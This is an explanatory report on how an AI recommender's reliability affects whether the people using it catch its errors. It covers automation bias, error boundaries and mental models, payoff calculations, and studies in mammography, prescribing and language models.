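# How an AI recommender's reliability affects people's ability to catch its errors in high-stakes decisions

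## The setting: an AI advises and a person decides

In AI-advised decision making, an AI system recommends a course of action and a person makes the final decision. Doctors, judges and loan officers all work with such systems. Breast cancer screening is a typical case. Software marks the regions it scores as suspicious on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. A radiologist looks at the marked image and decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. The software is the recommender and the radiologist is the operator. The recommender's reliability is the share of cases in which its recommendation is correct.

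An operator who always follows the recommender adds nothing to safety, since the result is the same as if the software had decided alone. The operator helps only by recognising when the advice is wrong, which even experienced people often fail to do.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten mammogram readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, read the same 60 with a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included many of the system's mistakes, so it was right on only 32 of the 60 cases (53%). It missed cancers in 14 cases and gave false alarms in the other 14. The median reader found 71% of the cancers the system missed when reading without it, and 39% when reading with it.

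The readers did better with AI on the false alarms. The median reader correctly cleared 21% of these scans unaided and 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes one healthy scan on which six of the ten readers marked a false finding alone and two did with AI. The software had marked that scan three times, but with suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers. The study is small, and the AI round always came second. Both changes would also occur if readers had become less willing to recall anyone in the second round.

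### Four outcomes

Every case ends in one of four ways, depending on whether the recommendation was right and whether the operator accepted it.

| | Recommendation is right | Recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | Justified acceptance | Overreliance |
| Operator rejects | False override | Caught error |

Other papers use different names for the same four cells. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls them successful accepts, false accepts, true overrides and false overrides. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses correct adherence, detrimental adherence, corrective overriding and detrimental overriding. The catch rate is the number of caught errors divided by the number of wrong recommendations. In the mammography study, an unmarked scan counts as a recommendation not to recall, so 39% is the catch rate for cancers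 the software missed. Overreliance in this sense refers only to the outcome, whether the operator trusted the software too much or looked hard at the scan and saw nothing.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the catch rate. A person who accepts every recommendation from an AI that is right in 75% of cases will also be right in 75% of cases, but will catch none of its errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same criticism of studies that measure how often people agree with an AI, because high agreement with an accurate system may be mere compliance.

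The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows how this can mislead a designer. In it, 240 people judged car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. The researchers built the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. When the conclusions agreed, seeing them still made people more likely to accept the advice, which increased both justified acceptance and overreliance. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing them made no difference. People were no better at telling good advice from bad.

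Some researchers define overreliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) requires the person to make a first judgement before seeing the advice, and counts overreliance only when the person abandons a correct first judgement for wrong advice. It excludes cases where the person was already wrong and the AI agreed, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or merely shared its opinion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports a similar measure from a study by Pesapane and colleagues. When the AI's view came after the radiologist's own, the advice led the radiologist to make a biased revision in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

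The choice of scheme matters. Readers in the NHS study missed about 61% of the cancers that the software had missed when they used AI, and about 29% of the same cancers without it, so roughly half of the misses with AI would probably have happened anyway. The strict count isolates the influence of the advice. The broader count is the relevant one for judging how much safety a person adds, because a cancer that both the software and the radiologist miss goes untreated whatever the reason.

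### Two ways to catch an error

An operator can reject wrong advice either because they already know the recommender is weak on this kind of case or because they have checked the case itself.

Bansal and colleagues use the example of a doctor who must decide whether to place a patient in a special and costly outpatient programme, with advice from an AI recommender that predicts readmission to hospital. Suppose the recommender is often wrong about older patients with high blood pressure. A doctor who has learnt this can discount its advice as soon as such a patient comes in. This doctor is using a mental model, a belief about which cases the recommender gets right. The model is useful to the extent that it matches the recommender's error boundary, the division between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Another doctor, who knows nothing about the recommender's weak spots, might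 instead check the case by talking to the patient and find that he has stopped taking his medication, a fact missing from the electronic records.

Experiments can almost completely separate learning when an AI fails from checking its advice against other evidence. Bansal and colleagues had online workers inspect objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. The rule that made an object defective was random and the workers had no way to work it out, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin failed. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a flight simulation at the other extreme. An automated aid announced events and told students which button to press. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges and map were always accurate. The aid's errors were spread evenly across the types of event, so students could not learn where it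 was weak and had to look at the gauge to catch them.

Most real work mixes knowing the boundary with checking the case, and the two fail under different conditions. Knowing the boundary takes little effort once the operator has learnt it, and it can protect someone who could not do the task alone, but it works only if the errors follow a stable pattern. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial on the mammography study in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced readers who are used to a good AI might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Checking the case requires no history with the recommender and can expose a kind of error nobody has seen before. However, it takes time on every case and works only if the operator can judge the matter from evidence that does not come from the recommender. Knowing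 where the recommender is weak also helps the operator decide which cases are worth a careful check.

### Deciding on advice and monitoring a machine

Much of the older research is about people who monitor automated systems, such as an autopilot or an automated chemical plant. The system acts by itself, and the operator watches it and steps in if something goes wrong, but doesn't have to judge each action. A radiologist with AI support, by contrast, has to give an answer on every scan.

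A person who monitors automation can miss a failure because they are attending to something else when it happens. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) defines complacency as sub-optimal monitoring of automation. A person who decides case by case has at least seen the case, so findings about monitoring do not automatically apply to advice. They are still relevant, though. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people doing diagnostic work gave in to wrong automated advice even when they had no second task to distract them. Skitka's simulation falls somewhere between the two jobs, because the aid gave advice event by event but the students were also steering with a joystick, which took most of their attention.

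### Commission, omission and automation bias

Researchers divide overreliance by the kind of mistake the recommender has made. A commission error is following a wrong directive or warning, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark. An omission error is missing a problem because the recommender failed to flag it, as when a radiologist passes over an unmarked tumour.

Skitka measured both in eighty students, half of whom had the aid. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six others. The report puts its reliability at 94% because it counts each kind of failure separately, but the aid was right on 88% of all events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although checking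 the gauges or the map would have exposed every one. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses per 100 events against 83.68 for students without it, because the aid helped so much when it was right. They underestimated its reliability, guessing on average about 81% for announcing events and 82% for its directives, so overconfidence in the aid cannot fully explain why they didn't check.

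Prescribing software also prevents some errors and causes others. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. Participants made somewhat more errors of omission than of commission, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of three conditions. Commission errors were more common in Skitka's experiment, so there seems to be no general rule about which type is more common.

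The best-known experiment on commission errors among radiologists is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale while seeing ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how the same readers would have done on those scans without advice.

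This is usually called automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues use the term for people's general tendency to favour automated suggestions. Jovchevski and colleagues take an older definition from a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and others, which covers errors of omission and commission made by using automated cues as a shortcut instead of "vigilant information seeking and processing". They apply the term only when contrary evidence was within reach, so a pilot who follows a wrong instruction that nothing in the cockpit contradicts has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

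Jovchevski and colleagues also separate a weak form, in which people do not consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. Two proposed explanations are that people save mental effort by relying on the machine's cue instead of searching, and that they trust the machine more than its performance warrants. The eye-tracking data from the mammography study partly fit the weak form. On the cancers that the software had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without. Detection fell far more, from 71% to 39%, so some readers may well have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Researchers have also documented the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people discount a system's advice after seeing it err, even where it outperforms them. This leads to false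 overrides.

### The central question

Concern about people supervising capable machines predates these experiments. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on process plants and flight decks to argue that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which is largely rare and abnormal situations. These situations require more skill than usual, but operators who mostly watch get little practice, so their skills decay. Engineers also install automation because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" and concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

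A similar worry applies to advice. A more reliable recommender gives its operator fewer errors from which to learn where it fails, and each check is less likely to find one. The effect on safety depends on how far the catch rate falls. If r is the reliability and c the catch rate, wrong advice gets past the operator in a share (1 − r)(1 − c) of all cases. As a hypothetical example, suppose a recommender is right 90% of the time and its operator catches 60% of its errors. Wrong advice then gets through in 4% of cases. If reliability rises to 95% and the catch rate stays at 60%, the figure drops to 2%. But if the catch rate falls to 20%, the figure is 4% again, and the better recommender has not improved safety. The experiments have to settle whether a better recommender makes its remaining errors harder for real operators to catch.

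## What an error boundary is and what makes one easy to learn

An operator who cannot check every case needs to know where the recommender tends to fail. Bansal and colleagues define this formally. Let x be a case, such as one patient's record, and let h(x) be the recommendation that the model h gives for it. The error boundary is a function f that takes the case and the recommendation and returns true if the recommendation is right and false if it is wrong:

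f : (x, h(x)) → {true, false}

The operator's mental model is a function m that returns true for the cases in which the operator trusts the recommender:

m : x′ → {true, false}

Here x′ is the set of case features the operator can see, which may not be the ones the AI uses. If the operator acts on m alone, overreliance occurs wherever m is true and f is false, and a false override occurs wherever m is false and f is true. A fuller mental model could give a probability instead of a yes or no, and could include the recommendation and the AI's stated confidence as inputs.

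### Boundary, accuracy and confidence

The error boundary is easy to confuse with the decision boundary, which is where a model switches from one answer to another. A readmission model's decision boundary separates the patients it predicts will return to hospital from those it predicts will not. Its error boundary separates the patients it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, and each of these groups will usually include some patients predicted to return and some predicted not to. A doctor might know exactly how the model reaches its answers, for instance that it flags everyone with three previous admissions, and still not know which patients that rule gets wrong.

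Accuracy measures how many cases fall on the right side of the error boundary, but not which ones. Suppose two recommenders are each right about 90% of patients. The first fails on every patient over 80 and no one else, while the second fails on one patient in ten at every age. A doctor who knows the first recommender's pattern can catch all of its errors by looking at the patient's age. The second recommender's errors follow no such pattern, so the doctor has to check each case.

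An average can also understate how often users run into the weak spots. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an economic analysis of AI whose quality varies from task to task, compares such an AI to a bridge. The pylons are questions the AI can answer, and the spans are questions on which it has to interpolate, with more risk on longer spans. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the 8-metre spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. A test that gave each span equal weight would make the AI look safer than its users find it.

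A model produces its stated confidence along with its answer, and both can be wrong in the same cases. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put 544 elementary questions to 18 current language models and had one of the 18, Claude Fable 5.2, label the failures. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Most of these failures came without any verbal warning. The researchers did not label the correct answers, so these figures don't show whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong.

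### What makes a boundary hard to learn

Bansal and colleagues single out two properties of the boundary and one of the task. The first property of the boundary is parsimony, or how simply someone can describe it. "The model is wrong about older patients with high blood pressure" is a parsimonious description, with two conditions that must both hold. Adding "and about younger patients with low blood pressure" makes it less parsimonious, because it then covers two separate groups of failures. In logical terms, each group is a conjunction and each condition within it is a literal. The researchers chose this notation so they could count complexity and vary it in an experiment.

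Stochasticity is how imperfectly the description separates errors from successes. If the model is wrong about every older patient with high blood pressure and right about everyone else, the boundary has no stochasticity. If it is wrong about only 90% of those patients, a doctor who discounts all such advice will wrongly override the model in one out of ten of these cases. This noise is one-sided because the model is always right about other patients. If it sometimes errs on them too, the noise is two-sided, and there is no group of patients for whom the model is always right.

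Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why an error boundary might be noisy. First, a model that generalises well often misclassifies a few unusual cases near its decision boundary because it uses a simpler rule, and those errors may follow no clear pattern. Second, the outcome may be partly unpredictable from the data, because important features are missing or the model captures their interactions poorly. Third, the model and the person may have different information. Two older patients with the same blood pressure may look alike to a doctor, while the model treats them differently because of a trend in their laboratory results. The model's successes and failures then seem random to the doctor.

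Noise from a mismatch exists only from the operator's point of view, so a designer could reduce it by showing the operator the missing feature. But this raises the dimensionality of the task, which is the number of features that describe each case, and gives the operator more possible boundaries to tell apart. If each feature takes two values, there are 12 possible rules of the form "small and round" with three features and 180 with ten. Extra features may make the model more accurate while making its errors harder to predict. Gans similarly finds, using a mathematical model, that even a sophisticated user is slow to learn where the AI is reliable when tasks vary along many dimensions.

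### The assembly-line experiments

Bansal and colleagues tested these properties with CAJA, a game-like platform where online workers inspected objects with advice from an AI called Marvin. In each round, a worker saw an object's features, such as colour, shape and size, and Marvin's verdict on whether the object was defective. The worker could accept the verdict or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Workers saw the result after every round. The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition, at an average of $20 an hour, and excluded the bottom quarter of performers to remove spam.

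Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. The researchers gave different workers equivalent rules, for example blue circles in place of red squares, so that one eye-catching colour or shape would not account for the result. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose.

When Marvin had only one kind of failure and the number of features stayed the same, scores rose as the rule gained conditions, even though the researchers define a rule with more conditions as less parsimonious. They attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. The experiments therefore give clearer support for having few kinds of failure than for having failures with short descriptions.

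A mental model can be partly right. Marvin failed on all small circles, but one worker first learnt to distrust it on small red ones, then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour was irrelevant. Bansal and colleagues call the worker's initial model over-fitted because it covered too few of the errors. An over-generalised model covers too many cases, as when a worker distrusts Marvin on every small object.

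To study noise, the researchers varied how often Marvin failed inside and outside the group described by the rule. In the one-sided conditions, it failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects in the group and on no others. The share of workers making the right choice rose over time to 100%. In the two-sided condition, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects in the group and 15% of the rest. The share of correct choices barely improved in this condition and stayed close to 50%.

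The experiment cannot separate the difficulty of learning a boundary with two-sided noise from the weak reward for using it. A worker who knew the rule should still have accepted Marvin's advice outside the group, but would have earned an average of only 1 cent a round for it (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when there was no noise outside the group. A worker who rejected all of Marvin's advice therefore lost very little.

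For the condition in which Marvin failed on 70% of the group, Bansal and colleagues point to many rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the workers trusted it. Given the payoffs, some of this distrust may have been sensible. Accepting advice inside the group lost an average of 10 cents, so a good worker would have computed the answer every time, including the 30% of cases in which Marvin was right.

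Discarding the bottom quarter of workers probably removed some who clicked carelessly, but it may also have removed people who tried to learn the boundary and failed. A curve that reaches 100% therefore describes only the more successful three-quarters. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable because the researchers applied the same cut to easy and hard boundaries, although fewer than 20 people per condition is a small sample.

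The task also made the error boundary much easier to learn than real work does. The features that defined Marvin's failures were on the screen, workers learned the right answer within moments, and the compute button was never wrong. A radiologist may wait a year or more to find out that a cleared scan contained a cancer, and cannot press a button for the right answer. But the workers had no expertise to draw on, while a radiologist may be able to guess which scans are hard for software. The experiments are good evidence about which boundaries are easier to learn, but a poor guide to how well professionals learn them.

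### How clean boundaries are in practice

Current language models behave quite differently from Marvin. They have a source of noise that Marvin did not, because the same input can fall on either side of the error boundary depending on which answer the model happens to generate. The best model tested by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into families of four near-identical versions and measured how often a model would get all four versions right four times each. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the figure was 92.4%. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on this stricter test came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the other half came from questions that it got right only some of the time.

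Failing one question was also only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in its family. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four versions. But chance alone does not explain the pattern. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three versions had only 11 failures in total. Something about that version made it hard for models, but a person would not expect the difference to matter.

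People's own sense of difficulty can be a poor guide to where a model will make errors. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that questions that were easy for people were also easy for the language models of the time, but that even larger models had no range of easy questions they always answered correctly. In the 2026 test, people's sense of difficulty was actively misleading, with a correlation of −0.64 between people's accuracy and models' accuracy across 19 types of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and the models struggled to count objects in pictures, which people found easy. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, so the negative correlation may not hold for ordinary use.

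An error boundary can be odd and still easy to learn. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, but people aren't confused by it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish how well an AI's abilities match what people expect from how clearly people can see where those abilities end. In the experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

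More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen the AI fail on simple diagrams (23 cents) and those who had seen it fail on complex ones (25 cents). The researchers suggest that both patterns were about equally easy to notice, so the surprising failures on simple diagrams did no extra harm. Bids show how willing people are to use an AI, not whether they would catch its mistakes, and Anthis and colleagues call for experiments that vary how learnable the pattern is. Such experiments are still scarce, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) also notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error.

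### What knowing the boundary is worth

We can calculate from Marvin's payoffs how much a worker gains from a perfect mental model of the error boundary. Let r be the recommender's reliability. A worker who accepts everything earns an average of 4r − 16(1 − r) = 20r − 16 cents a round, which is positive only if r is above 80%. Below that, a worker who knows nothing about the boundary does best to compute every answer, which earns nothing. A worker who knows the boundary perfectly accepts all the correct recommendations and computes the rest, earning 4r. Knowing the boundary is therefore worth 4r minus the larger of 20r − 16 and 0.

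| Reliability | Accept everything | Best policy without boundary knowledge | Perfect boundary knowledge | Value of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −4.0 cents | 0 | 2.4 cents | 2.4 cents |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 3.2 cents | 3.2 cents |
| 90% | 2.0 cents | 2.0 cents | 3.6 cents | 1.6 cents |
| 99% | 3.8 cents | 3.8 cents | 3.96 cents | 0.16 cents |

Knowing the error boundary is worth most when the recommender is 80% reliable, which is just good enough to follow blindly. Below 80%, this knowledge lets the worker use a recommender that would otherwise be worthless, and its value rises with reliability because there is more correct advice to use. Above 80%, the worker would accept the advice anyway, so the knowledge helps only by preventing errors, which become rarer as reliability rises. Each prevented error still saves 16 cents, but at 99% reliability there is only one to prevent in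 every hundred rounds, so a worker has little reason to spend effort learning where it will occur.

A larger penalty moves the peak towards higher reliability. If accepting a wrong recommendation costs L cents, blind acceptance pays only when r is above L/(4 + L), and above that point boundary knowledge is worth L(1 − r) cents a round. With a penalty of 396 cents, the break-even point is 99%. Knowing the boundary of a 99% reliable recommender is then worth 3.96 cents a round, about 25 times as much as with the original penalty. An operator may therefore be able to follow a recommender blindly when choosing a film, but badly need to know where an equally reliable one fails when choosing a treatment.

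Gans finds the same pattern with very different assumptions. In the model, the AI's expected error varies continuously from task to task, and the loss from an error depends on the stakes. Users who can see where the AI is reliable benefit from one that would not be worth using blindly, but this knowledge helps them less once the AI is good enough to use blindly. A larger AI is still uneven, just as doubling the number of pylons on the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long ones.

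Whether a rough rule is useful also depends on the stakes. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, the 18 models averaged 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions and 83% on visual ones, so "Be careful with pictures" is a true rule about these models. But a worker with Marvin's payoffs should ignore it, because accepting every answer unchecked breaks even at 80% accuracy, and 83% is above that. If a wrong answer cost 96 cents, the break-even point would be 96%, and the worker should accept the mathematical answers and do the visual questions without help. The accuracy figures are only illustrative, because the questions were selected to be hard for AI.

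All this assumes that the operator can always get the right answer alone. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, drop that assumption. Suppose a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the task oneself costs λ in effort and gives the right answer with probability a. The operator should then accept a recommendation if the chance that it is right is at least

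a − λ/(1 + β)

In Marvin's game, a = 1, β = 4 and λ = 1, which again gives a threshold of 80%. As the penalty β grows, the threshold rises towards a, the operator's own accuracy, but never passes it. High stakes are a reason to take more trouble over a decision, but however high they are, a doctor who would be right 90% of the time alone should accept advice that is 95% likely to be right.

### Whether a simpler, less capable AI can make a better team

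*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) suggests that if people work better with an AI whose failures they can predict, it might be worth giving up some accuracy to get one. The suggestion followed a study in the explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Participants played a small custom game, built in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which marines defended a base against waves of enemies. They could control all the marines themselves or hand some over to an AI.

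Druce and colleagues gave the AI simple faults that made it perform poorly in about a third of the waves. One version failed whenever there was an enemy in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. In Bansal's terms, this error boundary is a single conjunction of two literals with no noise, which should be easy to learn. The participants had between 50 and 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II and a strong incentive to work out when to use the AI. Yet the researchers found no evidence that the players' mental models or scores improved significantly until the players received explanations of the AI's behaviour.

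A rule can be short to state and still hard to find. Players had no reason to think an odd number of marines would matter. They tended to explain the AI's behavior in human terms, for instance by saying it was "scared of the big enemies". Some rejected correct explanations because they thought no person would fail that way. The surprising failures did more harm here than in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, perhaps because the pattern was obvious in the diagrams and hidden in the game.

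After the explanations, players made better choices about when to use the AI, and some also learnt to work around its faults by luring enemies out of the bottom-left quarter. Charles River Analytics' *CAMEL*, a summary by the company that led the project, reports the same improvements in understanding, use of the AI and scores, but gives no sample size. Even with a clear description, an operator still has to recognise the cases it applies to, which *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports is difficult.

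The study compared results with and without explanations but did not include a simpler, weaker AI, so it does not test whether a simpler AI makes a better team. The project's history offers some indirect support for that idea, because the first version of the game was so complex that the researchers thought it impossible to explain the AI's behaviour to a non-expert in about an hour. But the results also support keeping the AI as it is and explaining its failures.

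The 2020 study by Bansal and colleagues is a more direct test, although it used a simulated operator instead of people. The operator accepted the AI's advice when the AI's confidence was above a threshold. Otherwise it solved the task perfectly itself, with a deduction from the team's payoff. The researchers trained one set of models for accuracy, as usual, and another to maximise the team's expected payoff. On an artificial dataset designed to illustrate the idea, training the simpler type of model for team payoff lowered its accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's actual average payoff from 0.593 to 0.654.

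The results on real data were less encouraging. The researchers tried two types of model on four datasets, covering loans, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The team's actual payoff fell in all eight comparisons, although the expected payoff, which relies on the model's own confidence, usually rose or stayed the same. An exhaustive search of simplified versions found models with better actual payoffs on two of the four datasets, but the gains were less than 0.01.

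Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give a reason the idea might still be right for people. Suppose one AI can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable calculus. The second AI is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all of mathematics, and so get more wrong answers than a user who gives the first AI only arithmetic.

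Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements of how seeing one answer from a language model changed people's expectations of its answer to another question. They used these to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models of the time. GPT-4, the most capable, scored best when a user needed only 50% confidence to rely on a model and worst when the user needed 99%. But the scores at the 99% level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The expectations also came from a statistical model of people who had seen a single answer, and a user with months of experience might predict a model's performance more accurately.

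A less capable AI is not necessarily more consistent. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, had an 84% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries, but only a 53% chance of getting it right all four times. For GPT-6.2 Astra, both figures were about 98%. Choosing the weaker model in the hope of predictable failures would therefore bring more errors and less consistency. Druce and colleagues had a similar problem with an AI they trained to play the arcade game Amidar. It played well, but its score fell sharply when they made small changes to the game, such as removing enemies. It had memorised what to do in familiar situations, so its choices followed no general rule that could be explained to people.

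Even when the simpler AI is predictable, its advantage depends on how accurate the alternative is. Under Marvin's payoffs, an AI whose errors the operator can predict perfectly makes a better team than one that is right 90% of the time but whose errors nobody can predict, as long as the predictable AI is right more than 50% of the time. It needs to be right more than 75% of the time if the unpredictable AI is right 95% of the time, and more than 95% if the unpredictable AI is right 99% of the time. As AI gets better, it makes sense to give up less accuracy for predictability at a given level of stakes.

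Small gaps in the operator's knowledge can also reverse this comparison. With a predictable AI that is 80% reliable, an operator who catches every error earns 3.2 cents a round, slightly more than the 3 cents from blindly accepting the advice of a 95% reliable one. An operator who misses one error in ten earns only 2.88 cents. Higher stakes make this worse, because an AI that errs often gives the operator many chances to miss an error. With a penalty of 396 cents, the operator of the 80% reliable AI would have to catch about 96% of its errors to do as well as someone who ignored the AI and worked out every answer alone.

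## Learning the boundary from experience

Most operators get no description of a recommender's weak spots and have to find them case by case, which takes longer the more reliable the recommender is. If its reliability is r, errors make up a share 1 − r of cases, so seeing k errors takes an average of

k / (1 − r)

cases. Three errors are barely enough to suggest a pattern, and they take about 8 cases at 60% reliability but 300 at 99%.

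| Reliability | Average number of cases to see three errors | Chance of no error in the first 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.5 | Almost 0 |
| 90% | 30 | 4% |
| 95% | 60 | 21% |
| 99% | 300 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 97% |

The number of errors an operator sees also depends on luck. If errors fall at random, an operator who has handled 300 cases with a 99% reliable recommender has a 42% chance of having seen fewer than three errors.

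A long run without errors is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. After n correct recommendations in a row, the operator can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n, so after 300 the rate could still be as high as 1%. This is because the chance of n correct recommendations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true error rate is p, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this bound the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, it works for samples of more than 30.

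The rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. An operator needs to know how reliable the recommender is for each subgroup, but each subgroup has a smaller sample. Suppose only 10 of those 300 patients were over 80. Ten is too few for the shortcut, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26%. The recommender could therefore be wrong about a quarter of patients over 80 even though the doctor has seen no mistakes.

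The calculation assumes a perfectly attentive learner who sees and remembers every outcome, so the difficulty does not come from boredom or forgetfulness. Any loss of attention makes the boundary harder to learn.

Correct recommendations also help to locate the boundary, but only after an error. Suppose Marvin, the AI in the assembly-line game, fails on a small red circle, and the worker knows that its failures depend on two features. Marvin could be failing on objects that are small and red, small and round, or red and round. A correct recommendation on a small red square rules out small and red. If the boundary is noisy, however, one correct recommendation rules out nothing, and the worker has to wait for more errors.

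### Finding out which advice was wrong

An operator can encounter many AI errors without learning from them if nobody reveals which recommendations were wrong. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to look at 160 photographs of faces and state the probability that each person was over 21. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the unknown workings of an AI.) After each answer, the AI gave a recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participant could revise the probability. The AI was correct on 76.3% of the photographs, so each participant saw about 38 wrong recommendations, but nobody learned the true ages during the task.

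Participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it, with any probability above 50% counted as a judgement of "over 21". Their accuracy showed no clear trend over the 160 rounds, and 91% of them finished with a lower score than the AI alone. Telling half of the participants how accurate the AI was made no significant difference to their accuracy.

When the AI contradicted them, the participants who had been most certain changed their estimates most. Those who had put the probability that someone was over 21 at 10% or less went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%, while those just below 50% moved by only 8 points. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the opposite pattern. The AI answered "over" for about 83% of the people over 21 and 30% of those under, so this answer should multiply the odds by about 2.8, raising a belief of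 2.5% to about 7% and one of 45% to about 69%. This calculation takes the stated beliefs literally, though some participants who answered 2.5% were probably less sure than that, and it assumes that the AI and the participant make independent mistakes. Still, a strong contrary belief is an operator's best clue that the advice is wrong, and these participants discounted it heavily.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of feedback directly. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then received an AI assistant's advice on five of them. Some discussed each question with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint. The assistant was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them,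 and half the students learned the correct answer after each one. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and had the assistant recommend the wrong answer.

| Share of students who switched to the wrong answer | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
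| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how often students caught its error. With feedback, students who talked to the assistant caught its error on the fifth question 79% of the time if it had been wrong on the first four, and 33% of the time if it had been right on them. Students therefore learned from feedback how reliable the assistant had been, which made a good assistant's first error harder to catch. They could not learn its error boundary, because nothing about the first four questions indicated that it would fail on the fifth.

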